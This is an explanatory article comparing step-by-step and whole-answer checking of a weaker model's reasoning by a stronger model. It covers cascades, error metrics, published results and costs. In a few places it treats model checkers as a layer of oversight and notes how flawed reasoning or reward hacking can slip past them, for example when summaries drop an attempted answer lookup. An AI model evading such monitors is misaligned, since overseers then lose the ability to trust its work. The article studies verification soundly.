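# Checking a weaker model's reasoning step by step, compared with judging the whole answer

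## What can be checked in a model's answer?

One language model can check another's work in two main ways. It can judge the response as a whole, or it can go through the working step by step and look for the first mistake. Both are possible because current models write out their working when a question takes several stages. This working, which comes before or with the answer, is called a reasoning trace. A step is one unit of the trace, often a line or a sentence, that can be right or wrong on its own. The model that answers is the solver, and the model that judges its work is the checker. The checker is usually larger, more capable and more expensive than the solver.

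Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) caution in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that a model's written reasoning need not match the computation inside the network. Someone checking a reasoning trace can therefore find a bad argument in the text but cannot tell how the model actually reached its answer.

### Why have a stronger model check a weaker one?

The more common reason for checking a weaker model's answers is to save money. In a cascade, a cheap model answers every question, and an expensive model answers only those that fail a check. In *Adaptive Reasoning Executor*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) paid about 400 times as much per question for Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro as for a small Qwen model on easy maths and science questions. A cascade saves some of that difference if the expensive model costs less to judge an answer than to produce one,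 and if the cheap model is right often enough that most questions go no further.

The other reason is oversight of work that people cannot read in full. Grading 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level maths problems for *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took over 500 hours of expert labour, or more than two and a half hours per solution. Nobody can do that for every output of a widely used model, so one proposal is to have a model do the reading, as one layer of oversight among several. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tests this proposal. In oversight, the checker is not always stronger than the model it checks. The study used three frontier models as solvers and eight checkers, ranging from the comparatively weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5.

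The two motives differ in how much weight they give to a right answer reached by wrong steps. A business that wants cheap correct answers may not mind one. For oversight, this is the most important case because it has the same structure as reward hacking, in which a model reaches an acceptable result by an unacceptable route and the result doesn't reveal it.

### Three checks on one answer

A shop has 4 boxes of 15 pens, sells 24 and bags the rest in sixes. How many bags does it need? The solver writes:

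1. 4 × 15 = 60 pens.
2. 60 − 24 = 34 pens left.
3. 34 ÷ 6 is about 5.67, which rounds up to 6 bags.

The answer is right, but step 2 is wrong. The shop has 36 pens left, which fill exactly 6 bags. The solver's subtraction gave a number two too low, and rounding the number of bags still gave 6.

**Answer-key comparison** takes the solver's final answer and a known correct answer, and returns match or no match. Here 6 matches 6, so the response passes. The comparison doesn't include the working, so the number 34 has no effect. A short program can make the comparison, but a crude one will reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "2 hours" for "120 minutes", an example from *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025). The larger limitation is that someone must already know the answer, and most customers' questions, unlike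 exam questions, come without a key. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) therefore use the key only afterwards, to count the checker's mistakes. The checker sees the problem and the trace but not the key.

**A whole-answer check** takes the question and the full response, without an answer key, and returns one verdict. Ling and colleagues have the strong model reply "Pass" or "Fail" without any reasoning of its own. On the pens problem, "Pass" is right if the checker is asked whether the answer is correct, and "Fail" is right if it is asked whether the solution is correct. Studies also differ in how they score verdicts. Rajput and colleagues score them against the final answer, so they would count a "Fail" here as a false alarm, meaning a flag on correct work. Yeadon and colleagues score them against the reasoning, so they would count it as a catch.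 A bare "Fail" also doesn't show why the checker objected, since it may have spotted the 34 or objected to the rounding.

**A step-by-step check** takes the question and the response divided into steps, and labels each step up to the first incorrect one. In the version by Ling and colleagues, the strong model labels the steps [CORRECT] or [INCORRECT]. On the pens problem, a good checker would mark step 1 correct and step 2 incorrect, and leave step 3 unlabelled. Stopping there avoids having to decide whether step 3 is correct, since it is a sensible thing to do with 34 pens but relies on that false number. Pandit and colleagues, who label every step, count anything derived from an earlier mistake as incorrect, but other graders might accept step 3.

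Step labels contain more information than a single verdict. You can derive a verdict on the whole response from them, as Pandit and colleagues do by failing any solution with at least one incorrect step, but you can't recover the labels from the verdict. In the pens case, the labels also show that the 60 is safe to reuse. In a cascade, however, this stricter rule would send a correctly answered question to the expensive model because step 2 was flagged.

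Much of the literature uses "outcome" for both comparing the final answer with an answer key and judging the whole answer. V and colleagues, for example, define outcome verification as judging the final answer without inspecting intermediate steps, but then include models that read the entire solution. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) more clearly separates rule-based comparison with a known answer, models that score a complete response, and models that score each step. The distinction matters for any claim that outcome checks miss flawed reasoning. Comparison with an answer key always misses flawed reasoning when the final answer is right, because it examines only that answer. A model that reads the working could notice the flaw, so only experiments can show how often it fails to.

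### Right and wrong answers, sound and flawed reasoning

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be sound or flawed, which gives four combinations. Yeadon and colleagues counted how often each occurred in 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions so hard that strong models still fail many of them. Physicists labelled most of the solutions, two language models labelled all of them through a structured debate, and the lead author settled the disagreements. The table gives the count for each combination, along with a matching version of the pens problem.

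| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 60, then 36, then 6 bags (130 solutions) | 60, then 34, rounded up to 6 bags (24 solutions) |
| **Wrong answer** | 60, then 36, then 6 bags, but the key has 7 (none) | 60, then 34, rounded down to 5 bags (83 solutions) |

Answer-key comparison would flag the 83 wrong answers and pass the other 154, including the 24 that contain an error.

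The bottom-left cell is empty because, if the final answer counts as the last step of the trace, fully sound reasoning cannot end in a wrong answer unless the key or the question is faulty. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. They corrected the keys of the questions they kept, and dropped others that had more than one defensible answer. One dropped question, on metal fatigue, depended on an assumed maximum number of load cycles. The key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. With the original keys, some sound solutions would have been in the bottom-left cell, and comparing answers with the key would have wrongly flagged them as errors.

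### Counting what a checker catches

Suppose a checker reads 100 responses, of which 20 contain a reasoning error, and gives these results:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| **20 flawed responses** | 15 | 5 |
| **80 sound responses** | 8 | 72 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of flawed responses that the checker flags, here 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Specificity is the share of sound responses that it passes, here 72 out of 80, or 0.90. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 0.825. Plain accuracy would be 87%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a checker that passed every response would score 80%. That checker's balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

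F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are justified. Here precision is 15 out of 23, or 0.65, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.70. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so excellent precision cannot make up for poor recall.

Published scores are easy to misread because papers differ in which case they count as "positive" and in what they mean by F1. Yeadon and colleagues count a trace with an error as positive, while Pandit and colleagues count correct work as positive. Swapping the positive case raises F1 in this example from 0.70 to 0.92 for the same verdicts, but does not change balanced accuracy. Pandit and colleagues also report a "Balanced F1", the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct items and accuracy on incorrect ones. ProcessBench, an earlier test of finding first errors, calls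 that same quantity F1. It equals 0.82 in the example and is zero for a checker that passes everything.

Studies of cascades often report the missed-error rate, the share of the solver's wrong answers that the checker accepts. It equals one minus recall when recall is measured over wrong answers instead of flawed traces, so it would exclude the pens response.

None of these figures measures localisation, which means naming the first wrong step. A checker that objected to step 3 of the pens problem would get full credit for recall even though it missed the actual mistake. Yeadon and colleagues therefore also report a stricter score that counts a flag on the wrong step as a failure.

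### From trained scorers to prompted checkers

Using a separate model to mark solutions took hold in maths with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI team built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer matched the answer key, and trained a "verifier" to predict that label from the problem and the whole solution, without the key. At test time, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger would have. The team acknowledged that some solutions received the wrong label because they reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. They also found that a large solver with a small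 verifier did better than the reverse, and suspected that the verifiers often relied on rough cues instead of checking thoroughly.

A year later, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on outcomes with feedback on process, using the same problems. Their best system lowered final-answer error to 12.7%, from 16.8% in the best earlier work. Among solutions with a right answer, it cut the share containing a reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%. Those gains are over older systems, however, and the best system used a scorer trained on final answers. In the direct comparison, a model trained to imitate full human solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, close to the 23.5% for a model trained only on whether its final answers were right. But among solutions with right answers, 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's contained reasoning errors. For example, one solution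 from the second model correctly concluded that a man who changes his face mask six times a day uses 12 in two days, but stated that "there are 2 days in a day". The reasoning error rates are rough, because the 19.8% could be as high as 31.7% if one rater's objection were enough, or as low as 7.9% if both raters had to object.

A scorer trained only on final answers can also learn to judge individual steps, which complicates the contrast. Uesato and colleagues trained such a scorer, and it agreed 85% of the time with human-derived step labels but only 77% of the time with the answer-based labels it was trained on. They suggest that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, and they warn that this may not hold outside maths.

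*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used harder competition problems and far more step labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and used its scores to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The chosen solutions were correct on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two scorers were trained on different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with the same solutions for both, and step labels again gave better results. Labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. The researchers reasoned that anyone checking a solution without an answer key has to look for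 its first mistake anyway, so asking for the location adds little work.

Uesato and Lightman both trained dedicated scoring models and used them largely to pick the best of many attempts. A cascade has only one attempt and needs a yes-or-no judgment on it. Much current work gets this judgment by prompting a general model with written instructions, as Ling, Rajput and Yeadon each do with their colleagues. Such a checker needs no step labels for training and can explain its objection in words. In the direct comparisons that Liu and colleagues survey, models that write out a judgment typically beat models built on the same base model that return only a score, though they usually take longer.

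## How does a stronger model check reasoning step by step?

A step-by-step check is a short loop. Ling and colleagues built one with a small open model as solver and Gemini-2.5-Pro as checker. It runs like this:

1. The solver answers the question and shows its working.
2. The checker receives the question and the whole response, and splits the response into steps s₁, s₂, …, sₖ.
3. Beginning with s₁, the checker judges one step and writes [CORRECT] or [INCORRECT] after it.
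4. After [CORRECT], it goes on to the next step. After [INCORRECT], it stops, and the stronger model takes the question over and reasons it through at length.
5. If all k steps earn [CORRECT], the system returns the solver's answer as it stands.

On the pens problem, the loop stops at step 2, where the solver incorrectly wrote 34. Gemini starts again from the question, finds 36 pens left and returns 6 bags, the same answer as the solver's. If the solver had written 36, the loop would have accepted its answer after three [CORRECT] labels.

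In this basic version, it doesn't matter which step the checker flags. A checker that accepted the 34 but objected to the rounding would have triggered the same restart. The flag's location matters when the stronger model reuses the steps before it, or when a person wants to know what went wrong.

Anyone building such a loop must also decide how to split the trace into steps, how much of it to show the checker at once, how many calls to make, and whether to ask for a written assessment or a numeric score. Each choice affects which steps the checker flags.

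### Cutting the trace into steps

Researchers have not agreed on what a step is. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early to save money, lists four ways to divide reasoning into steps: by token or sentence, by paragraph, at special markers that the solver must print, or by prompting a model to divide it. Paragraphs are the most common choice.

Splitting reasoning at blank lines takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time and leaves the text unchanged. But there is little evidence that it produces sensible steps. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends it mainly by citing the precedent of the PRM800K labels, which used steps separated by line breaks, and concedes that explicit validation "remains limited". Blank lines also appear inside code and long algebra, so *Reasoning Jury* (2026) splits only where a blank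 line follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark.

Another option is to have the solver mark its own steps. Pandit and colleagues told their solvers to write exam-style proofs with a tag around each step. They still had to discard responses made of a few long, dense steps, where flagging a step does little to locate the mistake. *LogicTrack* (2026) sets a stricter format in which each step must state which context it relies on, give an explanation and draw a new conclusion. This makes checking easier but requires control over the solver's instructions.

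Ling and colleagues have the stronger model split the reasoning into steps, since it can group sentences by meaning. *Reasoning Jury* rejects this approach for long traces because the splits change from one run to the next and the model may alter the text. If the model corrects "60 − 24 = 34" to "60 − 24 = 36" while splitting, the error is gone before the check begins.

Two published prompts are designed to prevent this. The *SCOPE-RL* (2026) prompt tells the splitting model to keep hesitations and repetitions and not to judge whether any step is correct. But it also asks the model to describe what the solver is doing at each moment, which leaves room for paraphrase. The *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) prompt requires the pieces to join into exactly the original trace, which a program can check by comparing the two texts.

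*NCV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks each step into single claims, called nodes. It links the nodes in a graph where it is clear which claim depends on which, and in a simple chain where it is not. Step 3 of the pens problem would become two nodes, one for the quotient of 5.67 and one for rounding it up, with the second depending on the first. A graph can show which later claims rest on a mistake, whereas a numbered list only shows which claims came after it.

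### What the checker sees, and in how many calls

Ling's checker receives the full response before it labels the first step. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its theory on a checker that receives only the problem and the steps so far. This checker judges whether each new step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those are right.

A checker that needs only the earlier steps can work while the solver is still writing. In *LogicTrack*, a model translates each new step into formal logic that a program can test, and later steps may use only conclusions that have passed. In *ConfSpec* (2026), a draft model and a larger target model both write in paragraphs so that the system can verify one step at a time. Checking during writing saves the computation needed to finish a solution that would fail. It also prevents the checker from seeing the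 final answer, which might make it lenient if the answer looks plausible. The drawback is that the checker may flag a mistake the solver was about to correct.

The number of calls is a separate choice from what the checker is asked to report. Pandit and colleagues put the whole trace in one call and asked the checker either to name the first incorrect step or to give a yes or no for every step, in which case a program picked out the first no. Labelling every step mostly helped the more capable checkers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about ten points of Balanced F1 on finding the first error, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B lost nearly twelve. Pandit and colleagues suspect that labelling makes a checker examine each step more closely, which helps only if it can judge the steps correctly. They advise testing both instructions on the checker being used.

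Zhang and colleagues call the checker separately for each node. The checker receives the problem and the nodes it has already accepted, and answers yes or no in at most four tokens (word fragments). It answers three times, and the majority decides whether the node is accepted. In a stricter variant, a single no rejects the node. The first rejected node marks where the error is.

The paper tested this on ProcessBench, using a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters as the checker. The average F1 was 45.2 with one written check of each whole solution, 61.4 with yes-or-no votes on nodes, and 69.0 with written reasoning about every node. However, the paper's main results table lists the 69.0 under the yes-or-no votes.

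The benefit depended on the checker. With Llama-3.3-70B, voting on nodes scored 58.0, no better than writing eight checks and taking a vote. Asking a checker many small questions also gives it many chances to object. On the olympiad problems, Llama located 49.0% of errors, up from 31.0%, but recognised only 54.3% of sound solutions, down from 94.1%.

Zhang and colleagues report 28 tokens per solution for the votes and 177 for one written check. These figures evidently count only what the checker writes. Each call must also reread the problem and the earlier nodes, so one round of votes on a chain of ten nodes takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 node readings, compared with ten for a single call that checks the whole solution. Their formula for the work of checking also leaves out breaking the solution into nodes.

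### A written judgement or a score

A prompted checker can give its verdict in words, but with a process reward model someone has to choose the threshold below which a step's score counts as wrong. Suppose such a model scores the three steps of the pens problem 0.97, 0.42 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 correctly flags step 2 as the first wrong step. A threshold of 0.4 passes the whole solution, and a threshold of 0.98 wrongly flags step 1.

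The threshold has to be chosen using labelled examples. Pandit and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 on 100 of their expert-labelled responses and found that results varied considerably with the threshold. A company running a cascade would need a similar set of labelled responses from its own traffic.

A step's score can also be misleading. Pandit and colleagues object that process reward models measure whether a step could still lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step is true. This objection fits best when the training labels are generated automatically, by continuing the solution many times from a given step and counting how often the final answer is right. The false 34 would score well on that test, because dividing 34 by 6 and rounding up gives the correct answer of 6 bags every time. Models trained on human step labels, like the one Lightman and colleagues built, don't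 have this flaw.

### What counts as an error

Two careful checkers can label the same step differently because they apply different rules, for example on whether to accept a plausible claim without support. Pandit and colleagues gave such claims no credit when grading olympiad proofs. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then used it as though it held everywhere, and the graders marked the step incorrect. If a solution stated that a second case follows "by a similar argument", the graders had to confirm that the argument applied to that case.

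Missing cases are hard to assign to a step because the error is something the solver didn't write. In a toy example from the grading guide, a proof about all real numbers treats positives and negatives separately but proves the positive case only for whole numbers. Graders mark the step that concludes the positive case. The proof also omits zero. When a whole case is missing, graders mark the last step of the proof, since there is no better place for the error.

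In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained a checker for long mathematical solutions using a more forgiving rule. Their graders could class a step as "flawed but tolerable" if two or three sentences would fix it, and such steps did not count as errors. The strict rule suits proofs, where the argument itself is what matters, better than a cascade that answers everyday questions.

Steps that the solver later corrects are harder to judge. Suppose the solver writes "60 − 24 = 34", then "wait, that should be 36", then "36 ÷ 6 = 6 bags". Wu and colleagues instruct their checker to accept a step that a later one properly corrects, and to go by the last revision if there are several. They treat abandoned attempts similarly. The whole solution passes if the final conclusions are correct and at least one approach is sound, regardless of errors in the others.

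*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a related rule to find where failed solutions went wrong. It defines a critical error as a factual mistake or logical fallacy that disrupts the current line of reasoning and that the solver never recovers from. In *InT*, the solver checks its own reasoning using a reference solution, but a stronger model could follow the same rule.

Pandit's guide tells graders to record every error, however minor, with no exception for errors the solver later corrects. Under this rule, the solution would fail because of the 34, even though the solver corrected it in the next line. Pandit's solvers wrote up finished proofs, so this probably seldom happened. Similarly, a checker that sees only the steps so far can't allow for later corrections unless it waits for more steps, and a loop that stops at the first [INCORRECT] doesn't wait.

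Pandit's strict rule fails steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake, like step 3 of the pens problem. In the guide's example, step 1 is 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. Both count as incorrect, although 3 + 5 is 8. School examiners often "carry the error forward" instead, marking only the earliest false claim as wrong and giving credit for sound work built on it.

Marking later steps wrong because they build on an earlier error doesn't change which step is the first wrong one. Wu and colleagues ask only for the first error, so they don't have to decide how to label later steps, and Balcan and colleagues accept any output from their checker on those steps. The strict rule, which marks such steps wrong, does increase the number of steps labelled incorrect. Pandit's graders marked 780 of 1,860 steps incorrect, and an unknown share of those contain no new mistake. Under this rule,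 a checker that finds the original error but accepts the arithmetic built on it loses points on step labels but not on locating the first error.

Even with a rule for locating an error, experts don't always agree on where it is. Wu and colleagues had three experts mark each solution, and accepted an error if at least two of them placed it within a two-step window. Among the flawed solutions in their test set, all three experts agreed on 77% of the school-level ones and 85% of those from high-school competitions. Scoring a checker on whether it picks the exact step will therefore sometimes penalise it where the experts also disagreed.

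### Flagging too late and too early

Balcan and colleagues define these mistakes formally. Let y be the number of the first wrong step, with y = ∞ if every step is correct, and let ŷ be the checker's report. The checker makes a soundness mistake if it flags too late (ŷ > y) and a completeness mistake if it flags too early (ŷ < y). In the pens problem, y = 2, so a flag on step 3 or a verdict of "no errors" (ŷ = ∞) is too late, and a flag on step 1 is too early. Any flag on a fully correct solution is too early.

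They then ask how well a checker can learn to avoid each kind. In their model, solutions arrive one at a time in any order, even the worst one for the checker. The checker reports a location and then learns the true one. It starts with n candidate rules for judging steps and knows that exactly one is always right, but not which one.

If both kinds of mistake are acceptable, the checker can judge each step by a majority vote of the remaining candidates. Whenever the majority is wrong, the checker discards every candidate in it, which is at least half of those left. A checker that starts with n candidates therefore makes at most log₂ n mistakes, or 10 for 1,024 candidates.

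A checker that must never flag an error late has to flag a step whenever even one surviving candidate rejects it, and each false alarm may eliminate only that candidate. Balcan and colleagues prove that, with n candidates, such a checker need not make more than n − 1 mistakes, and that for some sets of candidates it cannot do better. With 1,024 candidates, that means 1,023 mistakes instead of 10. Their example of a bad case is a set in which each candidate rejects one particular solution and accepts all others.

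If one late flag is allowed, the checker in that case can accept everything until the one bad solution turns up, make its only mistake there, and use the right rule from then on. In general, allowing k late flags reduces the worst-case number of mistakes to the order of n^(1/(k+1)) for n candidates. For a million candidates, the paper's formula gives a limit of 999,999 mistakes with no late flags, about 1,400 with one and about 180 with two.

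The central theorem makes this trade-off exact. For any set of candidates and any number of permitted late flags, it gives the smallest limit on total mistakes that a deterministic checker can guarantee. This limit comes from a tree of partial solutions in which every branch is consistent with some candidate, and it measures how long an adversary can keep the checker uncertain. A similar result holds when each kind of mistake has its own weight.

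They also show that, under a mild assumption, learning to find the first wrong step in a full solution is exactly as hard as learning to judge the last step of a solution whose earlier steps are all correct, so in this theory checking one step at a time doesn't make learning harder.

A good checker could also help a weak solver reach correct solutions. If the solver has a one-in-two chance of writing a correct next step, its chance of getting ten in a row is 1 in 1,024. Ten correct steps become likely if a checker examines each step and asks for another attempt after every rejection. If too many attempts fail, the system gives up and answers "I don't know". How often it returns a flawed solution depends on the checker's late flags, which let wrong steps through. Early flags, which reject correct steps, mostly cause retries and make the system give up more often. This supports leaning towards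 early flags when a wrong answer would do serious harm.

A checker trained only on records of a perfect checker at work has no examples of what happens after wrongly rejecting a good step. In the paper's constructed example, such a mistake pushes the solver into a different mode, where it proposes a bad step that the training records almost never contain. A checker trained on the consequences of its own decisions avoids this problem. For the same amount of training data, its rate of accepting bad steps is lower by a factor that grows with the complexity of the set of candidate rules.

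These theorems apply to learners that receive corrections and have a perfect rule among their candidates. They don't predict how often a prompted Gemini will flag an error too late. They also address only whether steps are valid, and Balcan and colleagues note that valid steps need not make progress towards an answer. A response made up of true but useless statements could have every step marked [CORRECT].

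### Long traces that correct themselves

The loop suits short, tidy solutions, but current reasoning models often try an approach, recheck it, redo the calculation, drop the approach and return to it later. Yang and colleagues split failed traces at line breaks and found that more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step. The simple method works poorly on traces this long. Splitting at blank lines produces many fragments, some of them only a "wait" or a repeated sum, and a step may depend on a premise from a hundred steps earlier. The first false statement is also often one that the solver later withdraws, so a checker that stops there sends good answers to the stronger model.

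Wu and colleagues deal with this by condensing the trace first. In their Outcome-based Process Verifier (OPV), a general model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrites the trace as a clean solution, usually in 5 to 15 steps. It keeps the calculations and case analyses that lead to the final answer, drops dead ends and repeats, and is instructed not to add anything new. A second model, OPV-32B, then reads the problem and the condensed solution and reports the first wrong step with a short explanation, or −1 if it finds none. Despite its name, OPV doesn't compare answers with a key. Reasoning models already append their own summaries, but Wu and colleagues found that these left out crucial steps.

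Training for OPV-32B started with an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which checked each solution several times. Human experts labeled the solutions on which its reports disagreed most, along with a smaller share on which it was confident, in case it was wrong. The model then learned from these labels, and the cycle repeated.

In the last stage, a report that was wrong about whether an error existed received a reward of −1. A correct report of an error received a positive reward, which shrank as the reported step got further from the true one. The project produced over 40,000 expert-labelled solutions, about 2,200 of which became a test set called OPV-Bench.

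The table shows how often each checker correctly named the first wrong step or correctly found none. No checker had a reference answer, and each figure is based on the majority verdict from eight runs.

| Checker | OPV-Bench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| OPV-32B | 71.9% | 80.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (the model OPV started from) | 61.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 61.0% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.9% | 84.7% |
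| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 56.9% | 83.2% |

OPV-32B leads clearly on its own test set but trails the larger models on ProcessBench, whose solutions come from models that don't reason at length. The paper's headline F1 scores, 83.1 for OPV-32B and 76.3 for Qwen3-Max-Preview, measure only how well each model judges whether a solution contains an error.

Every model in the OPV-Bench column read condensed solutions, and the experts labelled condensed solutions too. The lead is therefore evidence for the training method, but it doesn't show that checking a condensed trace works better than checking the original. That second claim matters more to anyone who already has a strong general model to use as the checker.

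In a larger trial, OPV examined 674,000 entries from a public mathematical training set in which each solution's final answer had already passed a check. An entry was flagged as flawed if at least six of eight runs found an error, and 53,700 entries met this threshold. Experts reviewed 50 of the flagged entries and agreed that 44 were flawed. Based on this, Wu and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the whole set contains faulty reasoning.

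Two of the six false alarms occurred because the summaries of correct solutions left gaps in the logic. To save money, Wu and colleagues had reused the summaries already in the data for this trial. They see these two cases as a reason to summarize the solutions again when precision matters.

Condensing can also hide errors. If the summarising model corrects an error without noting it, or drops the passage that contains it, the checker receives a sound solution and passes it. This matters most for oversight, where a reader may need to see an abandoned attempt. For example, a solver might try to look up the answer, fail, and then solve the problem properly. A summary that keeps only the steps leading to the answer would omit the attempted lookup.

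## What do the two checks catch and cost in the same pipeline?

Ling and colleagues ran both checks in one pipeline with the same solvers, checker and questions. The solvers were Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, open models with about three billion parameters each. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked their answers and took over every question that failed the check. The questions came from GSM8K and from the high-school physics, chemistry and biology parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Costs are in dollars per 100 questions, and the paper doesn't report the cost of running Llama.

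| System | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K cost | MMLU accuracy | MMLU cost | Average accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 85.3% | 0.004 | 67.7% | 0.004 | 76.5% | 0.004 |
| Llama alone | 76.9% | – | 54.8% | – | 65.9% | – |
| Gemini alone | 96.4% | 1.804 | 94.6% | 1.592 | 95.5% | 1.698 |
| Qwen, whole-answer check | 93.5% | 0.297 | 92.8% | 0.693 | 93.2% | 0.495 |
| Qwen, step-by-step check | 93.7% | 0.511 | 93.0% | 0.894 | 93.4% | 0.703 |
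| Llama, whole-answer check | 92.1% | 0.376 | 90.0% | 0.671 | 91.1% | 0.524 |
| Llama, step-by-step check | 92.5% | 0.521 | 90.1% | 1.011 | 91.3% | 0.766 |

With Qwen as solver, the whole-answer check cut the cost by 71% compared with using Gemini alone, and the step-by-step check cut it by 59%. Accuracy fell by about two points, which Ling and colleagues call negligible, but wrong answers rose by about half with the whole-answer check, from 4.5% to 6.8%.

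### Do step labels catch more errors?

Ling and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step check is stricter, catches more errors and therefore gives higher accuracy. With Qwen, it costs 42% more and raises accuracy by 0.2 points, or about three of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K. Even if the two checks differed on only those three questions, chance alone would favor one check on all three a quarter of the time. The largest gain, with Llama on GSM8K, is about five questions, and chance would produce a five-to-nothing split one time in sixteen. All four comparisons favor the step-by-step check, so it may have a small real advantage.

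The paper reports neither the escalation rate nor the missed-error rate, so the claim about catching errors is an inference from accuracy and cost. The published figures put only wide limits on the missed-error rate. Qwen alone gets 14.7% of GSM8K wrong, and the pipeline with the whole-answer check gets 6.5% wrong, so the check missed at most 6.5 ÷ 14.7, or 44%, of Qwen's errors. Gemini alone gets 3.6% wrong. If its error rate is no higher on escalated questions, at least 2.9 points of the pipeline's errors are Qwen's, so the check missed at least 20% of Qwen's errors. The same calculation for the step-by-step check gives a range of 18% to 43%, which overlaps almost entirely with the whole-answer check's 20% to 44%.

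If the 0.2-point gain is real, the step-by-step check costs an extra $0.208 per 100 questions for 0.2 more right answers, or about $1.04 per extra right answer. Using Gemini for every question costs $1.203 more than the whole-answer pipeline and yields 2.3 more right answers, at about $0.52 each. Keeping the whole-answer check and sending a random 9% of questions straight to Gemini would therefore gain the same 0.2 points for about half the price of the step labels. The same holds for Llama, where extra right answers from Gemini cost even less. On easy questions with a final answer, these results give no financial reason to label steps.

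### Hard questions and reused steps

AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems that are far too hard for a three-billion-parameter model. Both solvers got two right (6.7%), and Gemini got 28 (93.3%).

| System | AIME accuracy | Cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 6.7% | $0.01 |
| Gemini alone | 93.3% | $15.32 |
| Qwen, whole-answer check | 93.3% | $15.33 |
| Qwen, step-by-step check | 93.3% | $15.63 |
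| Qwen, step-by-step check, verified steps reused | 93.3% | $12.34 |

Ling and colleagues report that Gemini judged all of the solver's answers incorrect, including the two that were right. Those two might have rested on flawed reasoning, in which case a check of the reasoning was right to reject them. Because every question is escalated, the cascade costs as much as Gemini alone, plus the cost of the solver and the check. Accuracy cannot fall below that of Gemini alone, because no solver answer reaches the user.

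The AIME figures also show what each check costs, since escalation is the same in both versions. The whole-answer check adds almost nothing. The step-by-step check adds about $0.30 per 100 questions, or 300 output tokens per question, for writing out the labelled steps. On GSM8K and MMLU, the step-by-step check with Qwen cost $0.21 and $0.20 more than the whole-answer check. Writing out the labelled steps could therefore account for the whole difference, although the amount of writing will vary with the solutions. Ling and colleagues attribute part of the extra cost to stricter checking that escalates more questions, but the costs alone don't show this.

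In the last row of the table, the system puts the sentences labelled [CORRECT] after the question and asks Gemini to reason from there. On AIME, this cut the cost by 21% compared with the ordinary step-by-step pipeline and by 19% compared with Gemini alone, with the same number of correct answers (28). But on GSM8K, the cost rose from $0.51 to $0.62, and accuracy fell from 93.7% to 93.2%, a difference of about seven questions.

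Ling and colleagues suggest that Gemini rechecks any steps it receives. On an easy problem, rechecking takes longer than solving the problem afresh and gives the model more chances to make a mistake. On a hard problem, rechecking is faster, because Gemini would otherwise spend much longer producing and doubting its own steps. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on 30 hard problems and one solver, with no reported repeat runs. The cost of the ordinary AIME pipelines also matches Gemini's standalone cost almost to the cent, which suggests that the researchers reused Gemini's standalone answers in those pipelines. If so, some of the 21% could be ordinary variation between runs.

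### What the published costs leave out

Working alone, Gemini wrote an average of 1,804 tokens per GSM8K question. At $10 per million output tokens, 100 questions cost $1.804. This calculation exactly matches the paper's figures for both GSM8K and MMLU, so Ling and colleagues leave out the cost of Gemini's input, the text it reads.

That omission favours the pipelines, because a checker has to read the solver's whole response. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, count an input token as an eighth of an output token for GPT-5-mini. At that ratio, a check that reads 500 tokens adds about $0.06 per 100 questions. The whole-answer pipeline on GSM8K would then cost about a fifth more, but would still be far cheaper than Gemini alone.

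The reported pipeline costs also don't match the paper's token counts. With the whole-answer check on GSM8K, the system wrote 560 tokens per question, of which Qwen wrote about 330. The other 230 should cost $0.23 per 100 questions, but the paper reports $0.297 for the pipeline. With step labels on MMLU, the reported cost is lower than the token counts imply. The step-by-step check with Qwen costs 73% more than the whole-answer check when recalculated from the token counts, not 42% more.

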